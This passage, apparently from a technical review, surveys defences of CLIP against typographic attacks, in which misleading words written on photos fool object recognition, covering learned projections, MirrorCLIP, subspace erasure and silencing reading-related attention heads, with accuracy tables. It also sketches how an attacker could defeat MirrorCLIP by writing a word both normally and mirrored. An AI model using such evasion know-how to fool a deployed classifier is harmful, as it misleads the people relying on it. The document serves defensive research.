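L₁ alone makes labelled and plain photos almost interchangeable but barely improves classification of the labelled ones. It preserves whatever distinguishes one photo from another, and much of that is unrelated to the category name. L₆ adds the link to the names and produces the main gain, about seven points on labelled photos and nearly nine on plain ones.

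The projection recognises objects best when trained with L₁, L₂ and L₆. As a compromise, Materzyńska and colleagues also used L₅ for the final model. This lowered accuracy by about a point on both kinds of photo, but the projection then matched far fewer word images to their strings. Adding L₃ and L₄ would have reduced these matches further, but also lowered accuracy slightly more. Someone who only wants protection against misleading labels could reasonably leave L₅ out.

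All of these versions classify plain photos less accurately than the full embedding, even though L₂ and L₆ train W on the same category names used in the test. The final version loses 6.35 points on plain photos and gains 7.58 on labelled ones. The writing still lowers its accuracy by almost ten points, compared with nearly 24 for the full embedding.

### Training without the penalty

Materzyńska and colleagues also trained both final versions with γ set to 0.

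| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Visual: plain photo to class label | 50.37 | 12.89 |
| Visual: labelled photo to class label | 40.62 | 9.40 |
| Visual: labelled photo to plain photo (real words) | 97.84 | 23.48 |
| Spelling: word image to string (real words) | 91.89 | 82.07 |
| Spelling: labelled photo to string (real words) | 90.30 | 76.78 |

Without the penalty, the visual projection's ImageNet accuracy drops from 50.37% to 12.89%, and the projection can no longer reliably match a photo with writing on it to the same photo without writing, which was one of its training tasks. The spelling projection also loses about 10 points on word images and 14 on labelled photos, but it still recognizes written words better than the full CLIP embedding does.

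Materzyńska and colleagues explain that an unconstrained W no longer preserves CLIP's original representation. It can stretch a few directions until they dominate every cosine similarity. An orthonormal W keeps all distances and angles within the subspace it selects, so it preserves what CLIP learned about the directions in it.

The minus signs may be part of why this is so damaging for the visual projection. A loss with a plus sign can lower the total only until it reaches zero, but one with a minus sign can keep lowering the total as it grows. If τ is 0.01, L₅ could in principle rise to about 200, and an unconstrained W can increase it much more freely at the expense of everything else. However, the spelling projection also has one minus term, L₁, so the sign alone does not explain the difference between the two projections. The published ablations show that orthogonality is crucial for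 this particular loss, but they do not test whether a version without L₅ would need it as much. Training the visual projection with L₁, L₂ and L₆ and no orthogonality penalty would help to settle this.

### The visual projection is not what remains after removing spelling

The orthogonality penalty makes the rows of each matrix perpendicular to one another. Neither loss makes the rows of the spelling matrix perpendicular to those of the visual matrix, and the researchers train the two matrices separately. The method is therefore not guaranteed to divide CLIP's space into two perpendicular parts, one for spelling and one for vision, although Materzyńska and colleagues suggest such a division when they write that it "delivers orthogonal subspaces of the CLIP vector space".

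The visual projection keeps 256 dimensions, fewer than the 448 perpendicular to the 64-dimensional spelling subspace, so the two projections do not split the embedding space completely. The two learned subspaces could be perpendicular, leaving 192 dimensions that belong to neither, or the visual subspace could contain the whole spelling subspace.

Anyone with the two trained matrices can measure the overlap. Let U_s and U_v be versions with exactly orthonormal columns, of sizes 512 × 64 and 512 × 256. The quantity

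‖U_sᵀU_v‖² / 64

is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the visual one contains the spelling one. For two random subspaces of these sizes it would average 256/512, or 0.5. Materzyńska and colleagues do not report it. A value near 0 would support the picture of two separate parts, while one near 0.5 would mean that training had done little to keep them apart.

Training a single 512 × 512 orthogonal matrix, with the spelling loss applied to its first 64 output coordinates and the visual loss to the other 448, would make the spelling and visual parts exact orthogonal complements. They might not work as well as the separate matrices, because directions that carry both spelling and appearance would have to be assigned to one part or divided between the two.

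### Testing the complement

A simpler experiment needs only the existing spelling projection. It replaces every image and text embedding v with v − U_sU_sᵀv, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats the tests on plain photos, labelled photos and word images. If all the spelling information lies in the projection's 64 dimensions, classification using the remainders should be about as accurate on labelled photos as on plain ones, and reading should fail. The next step would be to train a *new* spelling projection on the remainders. If it supports accurate reading, the original projection captured enough spelling directions to read words, but not all of them. Given how the dimension sweep works, I expect at least some reading ability to survive.

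The experiment needs a control, because removing any 64 dimensions may change accuracy. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) compared removing directions identified as noise from the embeddings of several vision-language models with removing the same number of random directions. ImageNet accuracy did not change when the noise was removed, but it generally fell when random directions were removed. The fall was severe for CLIP ViT-L/14, though one SigLIP2 model improved slightly. A fall in object accuracy after removing the spelling subspace would therefore be weak evidence of overlap unless it exceeded the fall from removing random subspaces of the same size.

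These findings also limit what we can conclude from the overlap measure. Two subspaces may share directions that carry almost no information, which would raise the measured overlap without making the separation worse.

Ordinary zero-shot classification could also miss spelling that remains in the image vector. As *DEFTS* points out, the classifier's answer depends only on the part of the image vector that lies in the span of the category names' text vectors. An image vector v is the sum of a part p inside that span and a part q perpendicular to it. For any category vector t, q · t = 0, so v · t = p · t. Rescaling v multiplies every category's score by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking.

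With 28 candidate names, for instance, the test can detect changes in at most 28 of the 512 dimensions. A projection could pass the test while leaving written words readable in the remaining dimensions. The experiment should therefore include a new spelling projection or a linear probe, since neither depends on a short list of names.

No one appears to have published this test for the 2022 spelling subspace. The closest experiment is probably in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, by Joseph and colleagues (2025). A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned collection. Joseph and colleagues looked for directions associated with writing by comparing plain ImageNet photos with copies that had words added, then suppressed those directions in CLIP's last layer. Accuracy on Materzyńska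 and colleagues' photographs of objects with misleading labels rose from 54% to 79%. Removing text-related directions can thus restore a good deal of object recognition. But Joseph and colleagues chose the directions differently and removed them before the final embedding, so their result does not show what lies outside the 64 dimensions of the spelling projection.

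## Splitting the embedding without training a projection

Training a projection takes labelled photos, text strings and several decisions about losses. Two other methods require less. One compares an image with its own mirror image and needs no example data. The other computes a subspace in closed form, which means it applies a formula to the averages and covariances of stored embeddings instead of optimising step by step.

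### Comparing an image with its reflection

A dog in a mirror still looks like a dog, but the word "cat" in a mirror is no longer readable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP in Mirror*, used this difference to build MirrorCLIP, which leaves CLIP itself unchanged. It works as follows:

1. Run the image encoder on the image to get the embedding X, and on its left-right mirror image to get F.
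2. Compare X and F coordinate by coordinate. A coordinate whose sign differs between them counts as textual, and one whose sign stays the same counts as visual.
3. Record this in two masks. Mₜ has a 1 at each textual coordinate and a 0 elsewhere, and Mᵥ is the reverse.
4. Apply the two filters,

visual part = F + X ⊙ Mᵥ

textual part = X ⊙ Mₜ + (X − F) ⊙ Mᵥ,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The visual part then replaces X for recognising objects, and the textual part replaces it for reading. The text vectors stay as they are.

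Each coordinate can be split into e = (X + F)/2, which mirroring leaves unchanged, and o = (X − F)/2, which changes sign. Then X = e + o and F = e − o, so their product is e² − o², and their signs differ exactly when |o| > |e|. At visual coordinates, the visual part is 2e and the textual part is 2o, so the filters separate the two components cleanly. At textual coordinates, the visual part is F and the textual part is X. The two parts don't add up to a multiple of X, so this is not a strict decomposition.

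### Checking the premise

Wang and colleagues checked their premise with ViT-B/32 on ten standard datasets and a modified copy of each. In the copies, every image had a wrong category name written on it, at a random position and in one of three fonts and eight colours. Adding the text lowered the average cosine between X and F from 0.9846 to 0.8225 and raised the share of textual coordinates from 6.8% to 24.3%.

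The average cosine for each dataset lies between 0.972 and 0.992 without text, but between 0.756 and 0.881 with it. A ResNet version of CLIP, with a quite different architecture, showed a similar fall, from 0.9783 to 0.8501. CLIP clearly represents ordinary lettering differently from mirrored lettering, while mirroring hardly affects how it represents most photographs.

Most of the rise in textual coordinates follows from the fall in cosine, so it doesn't show that particular coordinates specialise in text. If two vectors are at an angle θ to each other, their components along a randomly chosen direction have opposite signs with probability θ/180°. A cosine of 0.9846 corresponds to an angle of about 10° and one of 0.8225 to about 35°, so with randomly chosen axes we would expect the signs to differ in roughly 6% and 19% of coordinates.

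### Why the mask is not a subspace

MirrorCLIP relies on individual coordinates having meaning. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research to support this, but they describe that research as using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Those directions are mixtures of coordinates. CLIP's training loss depends only on cosines, which stay the same if the whole space rotates, so the loss itself does not favor any set of axes.

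The mask depends on the axes. If X = (1, 0.2) and F = (1, −0.2), the second coordinate is textual. Rotating both vectors by 45° gives (0.57, 0.85) and (0.85, 0.57). Their cosine is unchanged, but neither coordinate is textual.

The mask also changes with every image. A coordinate can be textual for one photo and visual for the next, so there is no fixed matrix U whose columns span the spelling directions. Materzyńska and colleagues apply the same projection to every image, so one can measure how far their spelling and visual subspaces overlap. MirrorCLIP has no fixed subspaces to compare, so tests for leakage have to use its outputs.

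### The mirrored view does most of the work

Wang and colleagues also classified images with each part of the method separately. The clean figures are averages over the ten original datasets, and the attacked figures also include three sets of photographs of objects with real misleading labels.

| Vector used to recognise the object | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| X, the original embedding | 61.59% | 37.56% |
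| X ⊙ Mᵥ, the hard mask | 61.69% | 45.97% |
| F + X ⊙ Mᵥ, the full visual filter | 61.95% | 54.38% |
| F, the mirrored embedding alone | 61.38% | 55.97% |

Only flipping the image (F) works slightly better on attacked images than the full filter. The hard mask, which uses the mirror image only to decide which coordinates of X to delete, gives less than half as much improvement as flipping. Most of the difference between F and the full filter comes from one dataset of satellite photos, where F scores 39.40% and the filter 25.44%. On the other nine datasets with synthetic words, they are nearly equal, at 53.0% and 52.8%.

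Mirrored lettering does lower performance, however. F averages 51.68% on the ten datasets with synthetic words, almost ten points below its score on the clean versions. The letters still cover part of the picture, and some may remain legible.

Wang and colleagues keep X in the visual filter because some images are already mirrored, as selfies often are. Flipping these images makes the word readable, and F alone falls to 37.56% on attacked images, while the full filter scores 50.30%. The full filter scores 1.6 points lower than F alone on ordinary images but almost 13 points higher on mirrored ones, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

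But the ablation leaves out an obvious alternative, the plain sum X + F. This sum stays the same if the input image is mirrored, doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and equals the visual filter at every visual coordinate. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether the mask helps recognise objects.

Images that are already mirrored should cause more trouble for the textual part, which otherwise helps CLIP read added words. Such images swap X and F in its formula, which reverses the sign of every coordinate in the vector that the readable version would have given. Wang and colleagues tested mirrored images only on object recognition.

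### Words that look the same in a mirror

MirrorCLIP helps less when the written word looks almost the same in a mirror. Wang and colleagues tested two groups of palindromes on three datasets. The first group has 26 words, such as "did" and "level", whose letters change shape when flipped ("did" becomes "bib"). With these words on the images, MirrorCLIP raised average accuracy from 45.88% to 59.73%, much as it does with other words. The words in the second group, "wow", "noon", "mom", "nun" and "minim", look almost the same when flipped. With these, average accuracy rose only from 52.44% to 57.73%, and accuracy on food photos fell from 79.79% to 76.02%.

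Wang and colleagues point out that such words are rare. They are somewhat less rare on signs, where capitals add words like "TOT" and stacking the letters vertically adds words like "TOMATO". An attacker who knew about the method could also write a misleading word twice, once normally and once mirrored, so that both views contained a readable copy. This would probably defeat the visual filter, though Wang and colleagues did not test it.

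### If a word adds the same vector to every photo

A fixed subspace requires example images, though not necessarily training. The simplest assumption is that writing "ladder" on a photo adds the same vector whatever the photo shows. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, studied this kind of additive structure in CLIP's embeddings of phrases such as "green house". Applied to an object o and a written word w, it would be

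u(o, w) = u₀ + a(o) + b(w).

In the best approximation, u₀ is the mean of all the embeddings, a(o) is the mean embedding of photos of object o, minus u₀, and b(w) is the mean embedding of photos with the word w, minus u₀. The vectors b(w) span a candidate spelling subspace whose dimension is at most the number of words minus one.

Trager and colleagues prove that text embeddings have exactly this structure when, for every image, the factors are independent under CLIP's own probabilities. The proof assumes that the image vectors span the whole space. For captions such as "an apple with the word iPad on it", independence would require the probability of "apple" to be the same whichever written word the caption mentioned. This is unlikely to hold exactly, because CLIP's vectors for an object and for its written name overlap.

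An approximation can still be useful. On a dataset of objects in different states, Trager and colleagues replaced 28,175 caption vectors with sums of vectors from a set of 360 averages, and accuracy at naming both the object and its state rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. They also used averaging to reduce the influence of backgrounds on bird classification. None of these experiments involves words in images. A direct test would be to photograph each object with each written word, leave some combinations out of the averages, and measure how well the averages predict the embeddings of those combinations.

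### Principal directions of the differences

If the additive model were exact, subtracting the embedding of a plain photo from that of the same photo with a word on it would give the same result for every photo. In practice the differences vary, and PCA can find the main directions among them:

1. For each photo, compute d = (embedding with the word) − (embedding without it).
2. Write the differences side by side as the columns of a matrix D.
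3. Take the k eigenvectors of DDᵀ with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of U.
4. Remove the subspace by replacing each embedding v with v − UUᵀv.

The PCA should skip the usual step of subtracting the mean difference, because the mean may be the direction that all lettering has in common. The photos should also show many different objects, because embeddings have length 1 and adding a word therefore reduces the object's share. In the example with four axes, the plain apple is (1, 0, 0, 0) after rescaling and the labelled one is (0.6, 0.48, 0, 0.64), so their difference, (−0.4, 0.48, 0, 0.64), includes some apple-look. With varied objects, this contamination doesn't build up along any single direction. If the unlabelled photo had a scrambled patch in place of the word, like the one Gjølbye and colleagues used, the subtraction would also cancel the effect of covering part of the photo.

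Difference vectors also capture the meaning a word shares with photographs of the object it names. In the same example, the label's contribution points in exactly the same direction as the text vector for "iPad", so removing that direction would reduce the category's vector to zeros.

*Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (2025) builds subspaces in a similar way, from the differences between pairs of CLIP text prompts, and uses them to find unusual images. Text prompts are less suitable for isolating spelling because their vectors mix spelling with appearance. For words in pictures, the closest tested method is in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, which selects its directions from a learned collection. There seems to be no published test of the plain PCA version on labelled photos.

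### Sparing the directions that photographs use

PCA on the differences ignores how much ordinary photographs vary along the directions it finds. An objective from Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2023), in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models*, could take this into account. They wanted one subspace each for nouns, adjectives, verbs and adverbs. If the columns of Xᵢ are the CLIP text vectors of the words in class i, they choose the matrix W with orthonormal columns that maximises

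(1 − λ)‖WᵀXᵢ‖² − λ Σⱼ ‖WᵀXⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over the other classes. The first term rewards directions in which the chosen class is prominent, and the second penalises directions in which the others are. The solution consists of the k leading eigenvectors of

(1 − λ)XᵢXᵢᵀ − λ Σⱼ XⱼXⱼᵀ.

If the data have a mean of zero, setting λ to 0 gives ordinary PCA on one class. Oldfield and colleagues set λ to ½ and correct for the fact that unit vectors lie on a sphere. Classifying images within the resulting subspaces improved ViT-B/32's accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets, and removing the adjective subspace prevented an image generator from imitating artists' styles.

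Oldfield and colleagues mention typographic attacks as a motivation but evaluate their method on ordinary classification and image generation. Their noun subspace is meant to retain objects, but a noun's text vector also contains its spelling, so the subspace would not help against an attack.

The formula is easy to adapt, however. One could replace Xᵢ with the difference vectors and the other classes with plain photos, minus their mean, and divide each term by its number of vectors. With λ at ½, an eigenvalue is then positive only if the differences are larger than the ordinary variation between photos along that direction, which suggests adding dimensions only while the eigenvalues are positive. The columns of W are exactly orthonormal, unlike the rows of a matrix trained with a penalty. This version is also untested.

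### Least-squares concept erasure

Another approach is to change the embeddings as little as possible while preventing a classifier from detecting a chosen property. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", describes a method for this. Let Z be the label to hide, for instance 1 for a photo with added text and 0 for a photo without. The embeddings *linearly guard* Z if, for every convex loss, no linear classifier can predict Z from them better than a constant guess can.

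Belrose and colleagues prove that this is true exactly when both groups have the same mean vector. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, replacing every embedding with its group's mean can't increase a linear classifier's average loss. If the means are equal, the classifier then receives the same vector every time, so it can't do better than a constant.

For two groups, let δ be the difference between their means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings. If Σ is invertible, the general formula reduces to

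r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ from each embedding so that the group means become equal. It has the smallest mean squared change of any affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed shift) that makes them equal. When the embeddings vary equally in all directions, their covariance Σ is a multiple of the identity and LEACE is an ordinary orthogonal projection around the mean. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, for data with zero mean and unit covariance, deleting a concept with a steering vector is this special case. When the embeddings vary more in some directions than others, the projection is usually oblique. It still moves embeddings along δ, but by an amount that depends on Σ.

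### What LEACE's guarantee leaves open

The guarantee covers only the chosen label. Suppose half the photos with text have "dog" written on them, which shifts the embedding by w, and the other half have "cat", which shifts it by −w. The photos with text then have the same mean embedding as those without, so δ is zero and LEACE changes nothing, even though both words can still mislead the model.

One could instead treat every word as its own class. With k words, LEACE removes up to k − 1 directions, so a vocabulary of more than 512 words could remove every direction in the embedding space. A possible compromise is to erase 26 labels, one for the presence of each letter. That would remove at most 26 directions. It would also apply to new words, but only to the extent that CLIP represents letters the same way across words.

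*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes further limits. The means are exactly equal only on the data used to fit the eraser, and non-linear classifiers may still recover the label. Even a linear classifier may recover it within a single category. For instance, writing might shift dog photos one way and car photos the other, so that the shifts cancel only in the overall average. He, Li and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings from four vision models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes, and found this kind of leakage in all four.

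They also prove, for two categories and a two-valued label, that if the hidden label is statistically associated with the task, no method can hide it both overall and within each category while preserving a linear signal for the task. In street photographs, the word "bakery" is strongly associated with bakeries, so it is better to fit an eraser on photos with randomly assigned words, like the training tuples of Materzyńska and colleagues. Random assignment avoids the conflict, though it doesn't ensure that the means match within each category.

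A smaller problem is that dividing each erased embedding by its length can make the group means differ again. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but the guarantee no longer holds for a linear probe trained on the rescaled vectors.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on language models by erasing gender and part-of-speech information. A paper by He and colleagues extended the tests to faces and to chest X-rays, where they tried to hide the presence of a chest tube. Neither paper tests LEACE on written words in images, and no other published work seems to either.

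### A closed-form test on written words

*Scendi Score* (Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia, 2024), a paper mainly about measuring the diversity of generated images, tests one closed-form method on labelled photos. The method uses least squares to find the matrix Γ that best predicts an image's embedding from its caption's embedding. To cancel a written word, it embeds a prompt such as "text reading 'cassette player' on top of image" as t and replaces the image embedding x with x − Γt.

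They wrote random category names on photos from ten ImageNet classes and clustered the embeddings. The clusters followed the written words before the correction and the contents of the photos afterwards. In another trial, every photo had "cassette player" written on it, and CLIP labelled most of them that way. After the correction, its labels matched the photos' contents much better. Subtracting t directly, without Γ, shifted the labels towards "french horn". This is probably because even matching image and text vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, so most of t has little to do with the image.

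These results are encouraging, but Ospanov and colleagues present them as plots, without the accuracy figures needed to compare them with other methods. The user also has to know which word to cancel, so text-recognition software would first have to identify an unknown label. For a given prompt, the method subtracts the same vector whether the word fills the picture or sits in a corner. It therefore shifts the embedding by a fixed amount rather than projecting out a spelling subspace.

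Much of the recent work on typographic attacks changes the encoder's attention heads rather than the final embedding. Liu and colleagues compared defences in November 2026 but included neither MirrorCLIP nor any closed-form subspace.

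## Suppressing reading inside the image encoder

The methods described so far try to remove the written word from CLIP's final embedding. In the example with four axes, this left 0.48 of iPad-look in the photo's embedding, because deleting that axis as well would have made real iPads unrecognisable.

But suppose the label's contribution reached the embedding through a part of the network that handles little else. Switching that part off would remove the whole contribution, (0, 0.48, 0, 0.64), and leave (0.6, 0, 0, 0), without any change to the text vectors. After rescaling, the photo would have a cosine of 0.6 with "apple" and 0 with "iPad", and photographs of real iPads would keep their iPad-look. CLIP's image encoder does seem to have parts that are nearly this specialized.

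### Layers, heads and the class token

The encoders are vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the image into square patches, 196 in ViT-B/16, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects a summary of the image. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 in ViT-B and 48 in ViT-bigG. In each layer, an attention stage moves information between tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token separately. Both stages add their result to the token instead of replacing it. After the last layer, a matrix P turns the class token into the embedding, and CLIP discards the patch tokens.

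The attention stage consists of several heads that work in parallel. To update the class token, a head computes a weight Aₜ for every token t, with all the weights adding up to 1, and a short value vector vₜ, which has 64 entries in ViT-B and ViT-L. It then adds

(Σₜ Aₜvₜ) W_O

to the class token, where W_O is a matrix that belongs to that head. A word on a sticker can therefore influence the embedding only if some head gives weight to the patches under the sticker, or to other patches that have already picked up information from them.

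Each stage of the encoder adds its output to the class token, so the final class token is a sum. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) wrote the embedding as one term per attention head, plus terms for the MLPs and the initial class token. To see which terms matter, they replaced some of them with their averages over many images. Replacing all the MLP terms lowered ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Among the attention terms, only those from the last four layers made much difference. This test measures only direct effects, and earlier layers still matter because later ones build on their output.

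Gandelsman and colleagues described each late head by searching a pool of 3,498 sentences for those whose text vectors best explain how its contribution varies between images. For one head in the second-to-last layer of ViT-L, the top result was "A photo with the letter V", followed by the same sentence with F, D, T and X. Other heads matched sentences about colours, textures or the number of objects. When they used these labels to find the heads for locations and averaged those heads out, ViT-L's accuracy on the hardest group of bird photos with misleading backgrounds rose from 48% to 73%.

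### Where the written word becomes readable

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, applied the same idea to typographic attacks. They first wrote a wrong category name at a random position on each photo in ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories. At every layer they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the written name. The five models they used range from ViT-B to ViT-bigG and come from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

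The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the first half of the network, improved steeply in the second half and exceeded 99% at the last layer in all five models. So the final class token contains almost all the information needed to tell the 100 written names apart.

These probes show when information about the word reaches the class token, but not where the network first recognises letters, because the patch tokens may represent the word well before any head passes it on. Both probes generally improved after attention stages and got worse after MLPs, so Hufe and colleagues looked for the source of this information among the attention heads.

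### Scoring and silencing heads

To score the heads, they placed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little of it, covering the lowest two rows of patches. A head's typographic attention score is

T = Σₓ (attention to text patches / attention to all patches),

where the sum runs over the images x and only attention from the class token counts. Dividing T by the number of images gives the average share of attention that goes to text. In ViT-B/16, which has 14 rows of patches, a head that spread its attention evenly would have a share of 2/14, or about 14%. A few heads in ViT-B scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe began to improve rapidly only after the layers that contain them.

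A high score alone doesn't prove that a head does any harm, so Hufe and colleagues selected heads by trial:

1. Rank all heads by T, highest first.
2. Set the next head's contribution to the class token to zero, along with those of the heads already selected.
3. If this doesn't improve accuracy on photos with added words, skip the head.
4. If it does, and accuracy on clean photos is less than 1 percentage point below the original model's, select the head.
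5. Stop when the loss on clean photos reaches that limit, or after ten skips in a row.

The patch tokens still receive the heads' contributions. The search requires labelled photos but no gradients, and for ViT-B it took about an hour on one GPU.

The table gives accuracies before and after silencing. Materzyńska and colleagues made the 2022 photo set by putting misleading sticky notes on objects.

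| Model | Heads silenced | 2022 photo set | ImageNet-100 with words | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 53.9 → 85.0 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 45.6 → 72.2 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 57.8 → 67.2 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 48.3 → 68.3 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 |

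Hufe and colleagues report that the selected heads make up between 4.5% and 10.1% of each model's total. Those percentages assume twelve heads per layer, which is right for ViT-B, but the larger models have sixteen. Gandelsman and colleagues count 64 heads in four layers of ViT-L. If only the totals are wrong, the true range is 3.4% to 7.6%.

The gains on ImageNet-100 are large and even, but the search used the same categories and the same way of adding text. The sticky notes are a harder test, where gains range from 9 to 31 points. ViT-L gained only 10 points on the 2022 set, where Defense-Prefix, Azuma and Matsui's method of training an extra token placed before the category names, brought the same model to 82.8%. *Dyslexify* did better than Defense-Prefix on two other collections of attack photos, with 71.0% against 62.2% on RTA-100 and 76.4% against 71.8% on PAINT. These collections contain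 between 110 and 1,000 pictures, so a ranking based on one of them means little.

Accuracy on clean photos changed by less than a percentage point in most cases. The largest loss was 1.74 points, for ViT-L on types of aircraft. Hufe and colleagues repeated the selection of heads for a skin-lesion classifier built on ViT-L. Misleading words had lowered its accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and silencing the heads raised it to 81.4%.

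Silencing makes the model worse at reading, and blurring any detected text before running CLIP protects ImageNet-100 photos better than silencing does. For separating words from objects, *Dyslexify* is more interesting as evidence about the encoder than as a defence.

### Turning the heads up and down

Hufe and colleagues then tested whether the selected heads cause the errors. In each of these heads, they set the class token's attention weight on itself to a value α and rescaled its weights on the patches to sum to 1 − α. As α rose from 0 to 1, CLIP became less likely to answer with the written label. The paper's formula and main text support this direction, though one figure caption has it reversed. Because the experiment changed only these weights, it is good evidence that the word reaches the class token through these heads.

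Setting α to 1 differs slightly from silencing the head. It stops the head from using information from the patches, but the head still adds a vector computed from the class token.

The encoder appears to adjust this weight on its own. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B, in layer 6, gives more weight to the patches when a photo has a word on it. When there is no text, most of the head's attention goes to the class token, so it passes on little information from the patches. On ordinary ImageNet-100 photos, the head's patch weights formed two clusters, and the photos in the higher cluster contained watermarks or copyright tags.

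### Scoring heads with random directions

An attention score shows where a head takes information from, but not what it passes on. A head might attend to the sticker and transmit its colour. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues published a score that depends on both. For a direction u in the space of a head's value vectors, they define the strength

F = Σₜ Aₜ(vₜ · u)

and calculate how F would change if the head attended slightly more to patch j:

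∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ(vⱼ · u − F),

where sⱼ is the raw attention score that a softmax turns into Aⱼ. Extra attention to one patch comes at the expense of all the others, so it raises F only if that patch contains more of u than the current weighted average does. Liu and colleagues keep the positive values and average them over the text patches, giving m₊, and over the remaining patches, giving m₋. The normalized text attribution score is m₊/(m₊ + m₋). A score of 0.5 means that a typical text patch matters no more than any other patch.

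They draw the directions u at random, sixteen for each dimension. They argue that a single head's space is small and contains relatively few unrelated concepts, so with enough draws, some direction will align with written words closely enough to isolate them.

However, the final score averages over all the random directions, not just the lucky ones, and there may be a simpler reason why it works. If the entries of u are independent normal variables with variance 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, the positive part of the derivative for patch j has an average of

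Aⱼ‖vⱼ − o‖ / √(2πd),

where o = Σₜ Aₜvₜ. This is large when a patch gets a lot of attention and its content differs from what the head passes on overall. No single direction has to match the concept of writing. (Liu and colleagues take the ratio before averaging, so the formula describes their score only approximately.) It would also explain why the results hardly changed with different random seeds, at least for most of the models.

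They consider only the last fifth of the layers, select the heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average, and set α to 1 in those heads. This uses 1,280 unlabelled photos with text added along one edge and takes less than a minute per model. Across five models, the average accuracy on the 2022 photo set was 78.7%, compared with 70.7% in the results Hufe and colleagues reported. Both methods lost about half a percentage point on clean photos.

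A few heads account for much of the gain. In ViT-H, changing 15 heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%. A stricter threshold that left only four heads still raised it to 66.5%, and a looser one that allowed 24 brought no improvement over 15.

The highest-scoring head in ViT-B under *Dyslexify* is halfway through the network, so a search of the last fifth can't find it, but changing the late heads still works. The written word probably passes through a chain of heads that can be interrupted at several points, and neither method's list is the definitive set of reading heads.

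### A dictionary for each head

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues replaced the random directions with learned ones. For each late head, they trained a sparse dictionary that rewrites the head's output using a few entries, called latents, from a list sixteen times as long as the output. A decoder then combines the latents from all the heads in a layer to predict what the attention stage adds to the token. Training requires photographs but no labels.

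The latents make a second score possible, the Clarity Score. One takes the N images that activate a latent most strongly, embeds them with CLIP as e₁, …, e_N, and averages the cosine over all pairs:

CS = [1 / N(N − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ).

A latent for Siamese cats has a high score because the images that activate it all look alike. A latent for lettering has a low score because it responds to product labels, book covers and watermarks that have little else in common. Liu and colleagues average the scores of each head's latents and suppress the heads that fall more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer. Unlike the text attribution score, this method requires no images with added text.

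The averages over five models are as follows, in percent. The last two rows belong to a conditional version of the method, described below.

| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | 2022 photo set | RTA-100 | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 67.8 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| *Dyslexify*, repeated by Liu and colleagues | 81.3 | 63.7 | 66.1 | 70.9 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 82.4 | 69.9 | 70.9 |
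| Text attribution score | 81.1 | 75.8 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Clarity Score, conditional | 81.4 | 76.8 | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| Text attribution score, conditional | 81.2 | 73.0 | 69.4 | 70.5 |

The Clarity Score raises accuracy on the 2022 set from 45.6% to 82.4% and lowers accuracy on clean photos by 1.0 point. The text attribution score raises accuracy on the 2022 set to 75.8% and lowers it on clean photos by 0.4 points.

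The figures for the 2022 set don't all cover the same photos, so comparing them requires some care. For the five models without a defence, the July percentages correspond to 94, 93, 83, 105 and 87 correct answers out of 180, and the November percentages to 74, 74, 63, 86 and 68 out of 160. The undefended models almost always got the 20 missing photos right, so those photos most likely have no misleading label. The percentages for Defense-Prefix and *Dyslexify* in the table fit 180 photos, so the newer method's lead over them is probably somewhat larger than it looks.

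Subtracting 20 correct answers per model from the July result as well lowers it from 78.7% to 76.0%, almost the same as the 75.8% from the learned dictionaries. Random directions therefore seem to work just as well for the text attribution score. An appendix to the November paper supports this. Ranking heads directly by their gradients, without a dictionary, predicted the effect of suppressing each head slightly better than the dictionary version did.

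The Clarity Score depends on the dictionaries, and it works better when each head has its own. When Liu and colleagues used a single dictionary of the same total size for all the heads in a layer, the rank correlation between a head's score and its measured effect fell from 0.71 to 0.49 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.40 to 0.12 in ViT-H/14.

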